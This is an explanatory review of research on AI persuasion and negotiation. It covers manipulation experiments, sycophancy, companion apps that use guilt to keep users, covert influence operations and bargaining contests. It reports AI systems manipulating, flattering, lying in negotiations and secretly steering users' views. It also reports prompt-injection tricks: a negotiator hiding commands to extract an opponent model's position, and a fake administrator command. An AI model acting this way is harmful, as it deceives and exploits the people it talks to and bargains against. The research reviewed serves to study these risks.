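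Feedback on whether a chatbot was right is common in some parts of life and almost absent in others. For example, someone who follows its advice on repairing a bicycle soon finds out whether the advice was right, while a voter who accepts its claims about immigration may never learn whether they were true.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

A chatbot can also pressure people without saying anything false. In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They could then act on their view, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

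The researchers gave two versions of the chatbot the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read the one-sided flip cards. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the chatbot was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was not. The researchers did not measure this in finance or health because they had checked their detection method only on policy conversations.

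The manipulative chatbot used more than three times as much manipulation as the chatbot given only a goal, but this made little difference to the results. On policy, both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no clear difference between the two. In finance, both again did better than the cards, and the manipulative chatbot outdid the other only at strengthening views that people already leaned toward. Its clearest advantage was in health, where it reversed more people's preferences than either the other chatbot or the cards. The chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences about supplements, possibly because Gemini's safeguards made it repetitive on medical subjects. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure, so a test in one country may not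 predict results in another.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they examined.

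A smaller experiment also found that a chatbot's tactics mattered less than its goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose among four responses to imaginary problems, three of them harmful. In emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking with a neutral chatbot. The rate was 42.3% with a chatbot that secretly favoured a harmful option, and 41.5% when such a chatbot also had a list of psychological tactics. In financial problems, both manipulative chatbots led to harmful switches in about 60% of cases. Most participants still described these chatbots as helpful. Nothing real was at stake, however, and people might take more care with their own money or friendships.

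### Flattery

A chatbot may also mislead people without being told to. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like agreement. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that didn't simply approve of what they had done. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair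 the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

Both groups talked with a chatbot, so this experiment can't show how sycophantic advice compares with no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without a chatbot and reached a more hopeful result. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

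This is probably because even a flattering chatbot gives people useful information. People's answers became more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. A more flattering version weakened the effect but still didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Personal quarrels are different because the chatbot gets only one side's account and has few independent facts to add. Politics may fall somewhere in between. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments on political topics in which sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no such effect in those experiments.

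A chatbot that agrees with people can also mislead them, even when every example it gives is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot that is given this guess might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules and so doesn't help people tell them apart.

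The chatbot's example looks like strong evidence for the wrong rule. Suppose one in 20 sets of even numbers goes up by two, and someone thinks the rules "all even" and "goes up by two" are equally likely. If the chatbot had picked its example at random from all the sets that fit the true rule, this one would be 20 times as likely under "goes up by two" as under "all even". By Bayes' rule, a person who assumes a random pick should now be 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%, sure of the wrong answer. Their reasoning is sound, but the assumption is false, because the chatbot chose the example to match their guess.

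In the experiment, 5.9% of the people who talked with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. More people dropped out of the random-examples group, but even counting every dropout as a failure, about a quarter of that group found the rule.

### Emotional pressure

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, pressure users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user of popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app responded with a tactic such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that it had something else to tell the user.

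The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times, though from a low base, since people normally write little after a goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

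## Has AI persuasion moved opinion outside experiments?

There is no good evidence so far that AI persuasion has changed public opinion on a large scale or decided an election. Researchers find large effects in experiments, but they pay people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Outside experiments, most people who get a political text from a chatbot ignore it, and people who use chatbots every day rarely bring up politics.

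Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion, which he thought "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Only half of that prediction has come true. In short written conversations, AI has now beaten every group of experts that Hackenburg and colleagues could recruit. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their conclusion that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability. But the strange outcomes are hard to find. Tadepalli points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, and none has had an obvious success with them.

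### Reaching people and convincing them

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second. In the world, both matter:

total change in opinion = number of people exposed × average persuasive effect on each of them

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin (2025) argues that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. In the 2026 contest, for example, the AI was less than three times as persuasive as random online workers. A post that moves 100,000 readers by 1 point has a larger total effect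 than a chatbot that moves 1,000 people by 13 points.

The two steps can also work against each other. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the researchers who ran the 2025 British experiments acknowledge that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people most may be the hardest to achieve in the real world.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading people with chatbots and with video advertisements. In their experiments, the two were about equally persuasive, and an effect of roughly 5 percentage points on support for a policy remained after five weeks. They then paid for real advertisements on Meta's platforms to find out how much it costs to get someone to talk with a chatbot.

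| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The last column is the cost per person divided by the effect. The chatbots look cheaper than the advertisement only because of an assumption about how much of the advertisement's effect would survive on YouTube, where people watch less attentively than in an experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this, and the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%. At 2%, the advertisement would cost the same per persuaded voter as the cheapest chatbot. At the median answer, 14%, it would cost about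 $7, far less than any of the chatbots.

The chatbots, by contrast, keep 100% of their experimental effect in this calculation. That is probably too high, because the people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the paid participants. Newer models have outperformed video advertisements in later experiments, so they would improve the chatbots' figures, but a campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to them.

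Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, or fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes if it showed the advertisement to 130 million American adults and the same share responded. The survey site had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for a campaign to gain 5,500 votes.

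### Chatbots that text voters

A growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a campaign run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person almost always writes the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter answers. The chatbot's skill in argument therefore can't help with getting a reply, which is the hardest part.

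Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Other figures are similar or lower. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result whether the chatbot helped.

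Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave NPR a more optimistic estimate. It said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. But it also said that its 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Part of the gap may be due to voters who received several texts.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and gets the response that Tadepalli reports:

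1. If 1.7% reply, the chatbot starts 17,000 conversations.
2. If 15% of those people stay, 2,550 have a long conversation.
3. If each of them moves by 13 points, as in the 2026 contest, the average across the whole million rises by 2,550 × 13 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.03 points.

An hour is a strict threshold for counting someone as having stayed, because conversations in the contest typically lasted 14 minutes. But even if all 17,000 people who replied moved by 13 points, the average would rise by only 0.22 points. Under Vector Political's most optimistic figures, in which 10% reply and 20% of those stay, it would rise by 0.26 points. Most of this effect would also fade within months.

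An ordinary text reminding people to vote can do more than the chatbot. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* describes research on the 2018 midterms, in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million people texted. If the chatbot persuaded 20% of the people who stayed, about the same share as in the college tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, it would gain about 500 supporters. But some of the extra voters brought out by texts will support the other side unless the campaign chooses its list carefully.

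### If people already talk to the chatbot every day

These calculations assume that the persuader has to find an audience, but a company whose chatbot people use every day already has one. If it could get its chatbot to hold one persuasive conversation with each of a million users, the average would rise by 13 points instead of 0.03.

In at least one conspicuous case, a chatbot raised politics uninvited. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company that wanted to do this without attracting attention would have to be subtler.

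Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that could search the web, read files and talk aloud, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, people in one of these groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

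The researchers measured the effects on a five-point scale. The table converts them to a scale from 0 to 100 and also includes the calculated effect of texting a million people.

| How the chatbot reaches people | Average shift across everyone |
|---|---|
| Campaign texts (calculated) | 0.03 points |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion (measured) | 1.2 points |
| One openly persuasive conversation with everyone (measured) | 12 points |

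The open conversation had almost the same effect as the AI in the British contest, although the country, topic and participants differed. Stealth persuasion had about a tenth of that effect, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to a little over 2 points. Daily use therefore makes a persuader far more powerful than a texting campaign, but much less powerful than the calculation with 13 points suggests.

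Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between stealth and open persuasion. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% had still never seen the subject mentioned. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so lack of exposure cut the average effect roughly in half.

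The other reason is that hearing the argument had little effect. Among people who heard it because they were in the stealth group, the estimated shift was about 2.4 points, a fifth of the shift from the open conversation. The median conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. The effect had probably also faded by the final survey in many cases. It was about twice as large among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal.

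An earlier test with the same users suggests that stealth persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid people to talk with the chatbot about social media and secretly told it to present social media favourably to half of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, more than half of which remained three weeks later. Stealth persuasion on basic income moved opinions by 0.03.

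Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to move opinions further. The third of the stealth group whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it 1.87 times on average, and the third with the fewest openings heard it 0.78 times, but their opinions moved about equally. This is weak evidence about repetition because even 1.87 brief mentions in eight weeks is very little exposure.

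Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried harder to persuade its users would lose them. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they did not detectably send fewer messages or trust it less, so the loss of users is still mostly hypothetical.

The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also post-train it to be more persuasive or give it biased sources. On the other hand, they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues.

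Elections come up even less often than the economy. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss them about once in 20 weeks, though some users raise the subject far more often than others, including the few who ask how to vote. Politics and social issues more broadly appeared in 5.75% of the conversations, or about once every two weeks for the same person. A company that tried to move users generally to the left or right would therefore have many more chances to do so than a company promoting a single cause, but outsiders would also have more chances to notice.

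### Advertisements and polls

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements worked, the polls should have partly missed a late swing to the Republicans. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

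This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. Polls can be wrong because the people who answer them don't represent the voters or because turnout is unusual, and an error of four points could easily hide a small benefit from advertising. The last polls would also already count anyone who had changed their mind by then. The texting campaign in the example above would change the average by 0.03 points, less than a hundredth of the polling error, so the result would look the same whether or not such chatbots worked.

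An AI-generated advertisement also can't answer objections or give a viewer 25 facts, which are a chatbot's main strengths. Some voters may resent the use of AI. The polling website FiftyPlusOne cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The spending is therefore weak evidence about AI conversations, which campaigns used much less. In a survey of campaign professionals published by the newsletter Anchor Change, 65% used AI for research and only 18% for chatbots or automatic replies to voters.

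### Covert accounts

Governments and companies can also try to persuade people through accounts that hide who runs them. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far operations spread. Many of them got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

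Other networks have had similar trouble finding an audience. *Digital yard signs*, an analysis from Clemson University, describes a network of political accounts on X that averaged 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September, the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes. Its accounts only replied to other people's posts, so their messages still reached real readers, and a typical reply got several dozen views. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

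These operations failed mainly at getting attention, so they don't show whether their arguments would have persuaded an audience. Investigators may also be catching only the clumsy ones. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not what an intelligence agency does with an open model on the agency's computers. An operation that reached tens of millions of people would be difficult to hide. One that talks privately with a few thousand carefully chosen people could more plausibly go undetected, and we can learn almost nothing about such operations from the public evidence.

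### An audience that asked for arguments

The University of Zurich's covert Reddit experiment in 2025 is the best-known case of AI apparently changing many people's minds outside a laboratory. It fits the exposure account, because users of r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The same replies might have had no effect on a football forum.

The experiment can't show how much the AI added. The ranking compared the AI accounts with ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so the two groups differed in more than skill. Users reported their own changes of mind, and a public thank-you for a good argument may not mean a lasting change of view. The team also scrapped the study, so other researchers have no full published analysis to check.

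The ethical faults were more serious. Besides the lack of consent and the invented personal histories, one account posed as a trauma counsellor, which could have led people to reveal painful things about themselves or rely on its advice.

Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to gain power illegitimately will also lie. This is a fair point about what malicious persuaders could do, but it doesn't make the measured effect more reliable, and they would still have to find people who want to hear their arguments.

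### Is getting attention part of persuasion?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and expects the shortage of attention to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. This limit applies to good causes as well as bad ones, because a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory or help them quit smoking can't help people who never open it.

Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments may not hold their beliefs very strongly and tend to trust the chatbot by default. The basic income experiment gives this some support. If anything, the open conversation had less effect on people with views further from the middle of the scale, though that result depends on how the researchers analysed the data. But the conversation still moved people by 12 points on average, so weak beliefs among volunteers can't be the main reason AI persuasion is hard to find outside experiments.

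Linch's lower estimate of AI's abilities depends on a broad definition of persuasion that includes getting attention. The experiments use a narrower definition, under which a chatbot may be an excellent persuader even if nobody answers it.

Even on the broad definition, the midterms were a poor test of what AI can do. Campaigns chose which voters to contact, usually wrote the first text themselves and gave the chatbots approved material to work from. Many voters also disliked political texts before chatbots began sending them. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five a day and found them "super, super annoying". A low reply rate is at least partly due to that dislike.

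## How well do AI systems negotiate?

The strongest AI systems now bargain about as well as trained business students, and one did better than the students when price was the only issue. Weaker systems often concede too much. Some can work out what the other side wants but then give it away without getting anything in return.

Negotiating is harder than persuading a survey participant. A participant who is persuaded to rate a flight tax at 55 instead of 40 loses nothing, but a negotiator who is persuaded to accept a worse deal bears the loss. Negotiators have their own interests, can often walk away and deal with someone else, and know that the other side may gain by misleading them. We therefore can't infer how well AI would negotiate from its lead over expert persuaders in written conversations.

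### Dividing a surplus and enlarging it

A negotiator's reservation value is the worst deal they would accept rather than walk away. Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle and won't take less than £60, because a shop has offered her that much. A buyer will pay up to £100, the price of a similar bicycle elsewhere. Any price between £60 and £100 leaves both better off than no deal, so this is the range of possible agreement. If the shop had offered her £110, the range would be empty and they should both walk away.

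The two of them have a surplus of £40 to divide. At a price of £80, each gets £20. If the seller convinces the buyer that someone else has offered £90, he might pay £92, which would give her £32 of the £40. This is claiming value, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Persuasion can move the price within the range, but it can't raise the price above £100 unless it also changes the buyer's reservation value, for instance by convincing him that the other bicycle has a cracked frame.

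Creating value means finding a deal that is worth more to the two sides together. Suppose a bakery and a supplier have agreed on the price of an oven but not on when it will be delivered or paid for. Fast delivery is worth £300 to the bakery, and slow delivery is worth £100 to the supplier. Late payment is worth £100 to the bakery, and immediate payment is worth £300 to the supplier.

| Deal | Worth to the bakery | Worth to the supplier |
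|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | £200 | £200 |
| Fast delivery, immediate payment | £300 | £300 |
| Slow delivery, late payment | £100 | £100 |

If each side gives way on the issue it cares about less, both do £100 better than if they meet halfway. To find this trade, at least one of them has to reveal what it wants most. That is risky, because a supplier who learns that the bakery urgently needs an oven could reopen negotiations over the price.

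### Persuading people with better deals

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them why. Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful as Democratic leader in the US Senate although many senators disliked and distrusted him. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap, so that they got seats they valued more and owed him a favor.

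An AI that knew what thousands of people wanted could find far more of these trades than Johnson did. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and expects that bound to be well above human ability for sufficiently intelligent models.

This account works for the oven but not for the bicycle. When only the price is left to settle, there is nothing to trade, and true statements about the buyer's interests won't get him to pay £92 instead of £80. The account also depends on the persuader being able to find out what people want, which they often have good reason to hide.

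Deals that benefit everyone who makes them can still harm other people. Binder worries that each person may gain from trading with a powerful AI while preferring that it had less power. Someone who refuses to trade gives up all the benefits but does almost nothing to stop others from trading. Competition between AI systems might limit how much any one system could take, but Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because the system that finds the best trades could use its gains to improve its position.

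### How Cicero played Diplomacy

The best-known test of AI negotiation is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe just before the First World War. Before each turn, players talk privately in pairs. Then everyone moves at once, and promises aren't binding. Attacks often need another player's support, so a player who can't find allies rarely does well.

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described Cicero, a program from Meta that combined a language model with a separate planning system. The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and had trained on nearly 13 million messages from online games. Cicero chose its messages in five steps:

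1. The planning system predicts every player's next moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses the move for Cicero that does best against those predictions.
3. For the player Cicero is about to write to, it picks the move that would help Cicero most, considering only moves that this player might plausibly make.
4. The language model writes a message that fits this pair of moves, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria.
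5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

The predictions in the first step assume that each player tries to maximise:

expected result − λ × distance from typical human play

Typical human play here means what people did in past games after similar conversations. If λ is large, the system predicts that players will act as people usually do, including keeping the agreements they have just made, and if λ is small, it predicts that they will do whatever serves them best. Cicero could therefore factor in players' promises without assuming they would keep them.

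In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce, and its next moves depended on England's reply. If England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and withdrew its own. If England replied with hostility, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast. If England demanded that Cicero also abandon two territories, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place.

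Tying messages to plans also made them more reliable. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its next moves, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who had not been told they were facing an AI in those games. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 with at least five.

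### Strategy or persuasion?

A player can score well in Diplomacy through good moves or good messages. To separate the two, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). They recorded each player's planned moves before the players talked. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the suggested move but then made it.

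People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, while Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded only 10.9% of the time. Yet Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Cicero also ended with more territory than people did, on average, whichever of the seven countries it played.

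Messages made little difference when Cicero played against copies of itself. In 180 such games, a copy that sent messages about planned moves gained at most 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than one that sent random messages from old games, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, a copy playing France gained 2.8 more centres than one playing Russia.

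Distrust may explain part of Cicero's weak persuasion. Players in these games knew that some opponents were bots, and became good at spotting them. They thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other.

### Newer models at the same game

Language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. They had each model play France 20 times against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, but 6% to 14% of orders were invalid.

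Good relations may even have lowered one model's score. OpenAI's o3 stayed on friendly terms with its neighbours while it built a large army, but did not clearly outscore the Chinese model Kimi K2. When the researchers removed all messages, o3 did clearly better than Kimi K2. The researchers suspect that o3's alliances had made it less likely to take its allies' territory.

Duffy and colleagues also made every other country Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one of several methods. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations more than twice as much. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other countries, so these results show weaknesses in that model and are weak evidence about people,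 who respond well to facts.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight were associated with gaining territory, most strongly discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24) and building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, and players who are doing well may simply find it easier to be friendly.

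When Li and colleagues had three small models write replies at 1,000 points in these games, the models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training on 18,420 messages from successful human turns made their style more human, but the researchers did not test whether the training helped them win.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest, in which MIT researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. Every negotiator ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and faced every other one over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

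The researchers had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest.

| | Warm negotiators | Dominant negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No clear advantage |
| Own share, once they had a deal | Smaller | Larger |
| Joint value, once they had a deal | No clear difference | Lower |

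Warm negotiators still earned more overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, because fewer of their negotiations failed and a failed negotiation earns nothing. But contestants chose their own instructions, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The overall winner's instructions required the model to prepare before writing anything by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away price, considering what the other side might want and comparing several strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

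The negotiator that claimed the most value did so by hiding commands in its messages, a trick that wouldn't work on a person. The commands made the opposing model reveal its bargaining position, and the negotiator then pressed for those terms. The other negotiators' ratings of the experience put this negotiator in the bottom 4%, which ruined its overall score. A company that deals with the same suppliers every year might be hurt just as much if they disliked negotiating with it.

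### Bargaining with business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had MBA students at an elite American business school bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 sessions about the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. That would mean buying the bicycle in the earlier example at about £76 instead of £80. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its advantage may have come from that role.

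The students did better against GPT-5 in a job negotiation with several issues. In 40 sessions they took 53.8% of the surplus, which was too close to half to show that either side was better. The students had just received coaching on how to trade concessions, and GPT-5 had added software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round.

Some models also create more value than people do. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students reached 87% of the largest possible surplus on average, while pairs of GPT-5 models reached 96%. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 models reached 80%, or 90% with the planning software.

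Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge to look for lies in negotiations between models. The judge found a lie rate of 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.3% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponent tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in negotiations over price alone. The researchers suggest that haggling over a price relies more on claims nobody can check, such as a rival offer.

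### When one side has the better model

When two people let AI bargain for them, one may have a better model than the other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings in an office marketplace without a human approving each deal. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, a random half of the participants had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the rest had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

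For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

People hardly noticed the difference, and rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Someone with a weaker model might therefore keep getting worse prices without looking for a better model.

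Telling Claude to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference, but dominant instructions increased a negotiator's share in the MIT competition. The competition had several hundred times as many negotiations, so it could detect much smaller effects. Its contestants also all used the same model, so they differed only in their instructions.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models got better deals in simulated consumer sales. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's in these sales, whereas the two mattered about equally in Anthropic's market.

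### Conceding too early

Many models concede sooner than a person would. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes bargaining games in which groups of people and groups of models gained about the same in total. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted. People conceded less and had more of their proposals refused.

In the property sale described in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models acting as sellers ignored their instructions and revealed early on the lowest price they would accept, $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000, the middle of the range, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000 in either role. That price is excellent for a buyer but leaves a seller with none of the surplus.

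AI negotiators can also give in to persistence. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Schneider and colleagues in which people easily exploited AI negotiators by refusing to give up or by writing messages designed to override their instructions. Unlike a person, who can end the conversation when tired of haggling, a model that always answers gives the other side unlimited attempts.

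Knowing more about the other side doesn't always help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

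The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it tended to satisfy them without asking for enough in return. Final prices depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what the two sides valued. The final deals were no more efficient when each side had to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer.

This is a problem for Binder's account, at least with current models of this kind, because an AI that knows what everyone wants still has to use that knowledge to make trades. But Cosentino and colleagues tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and the near-perfect deals between GPT-5 models suggest that stronger systems may already do better.

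### A go-between that both sides can confide in

A model that concedes too easily could still be useful as a neutral intermediary, because an intermediary doesn't bargain for anyone. Yang and Nyarko tested this with pairs of Americans who negotiated the sale of a web domain. A geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake, and a small business owner wanted it.

After two people agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. The model saw the original deal and the pair's messages but not their confidential instructions, so it knew only what they chose to reveal about those.

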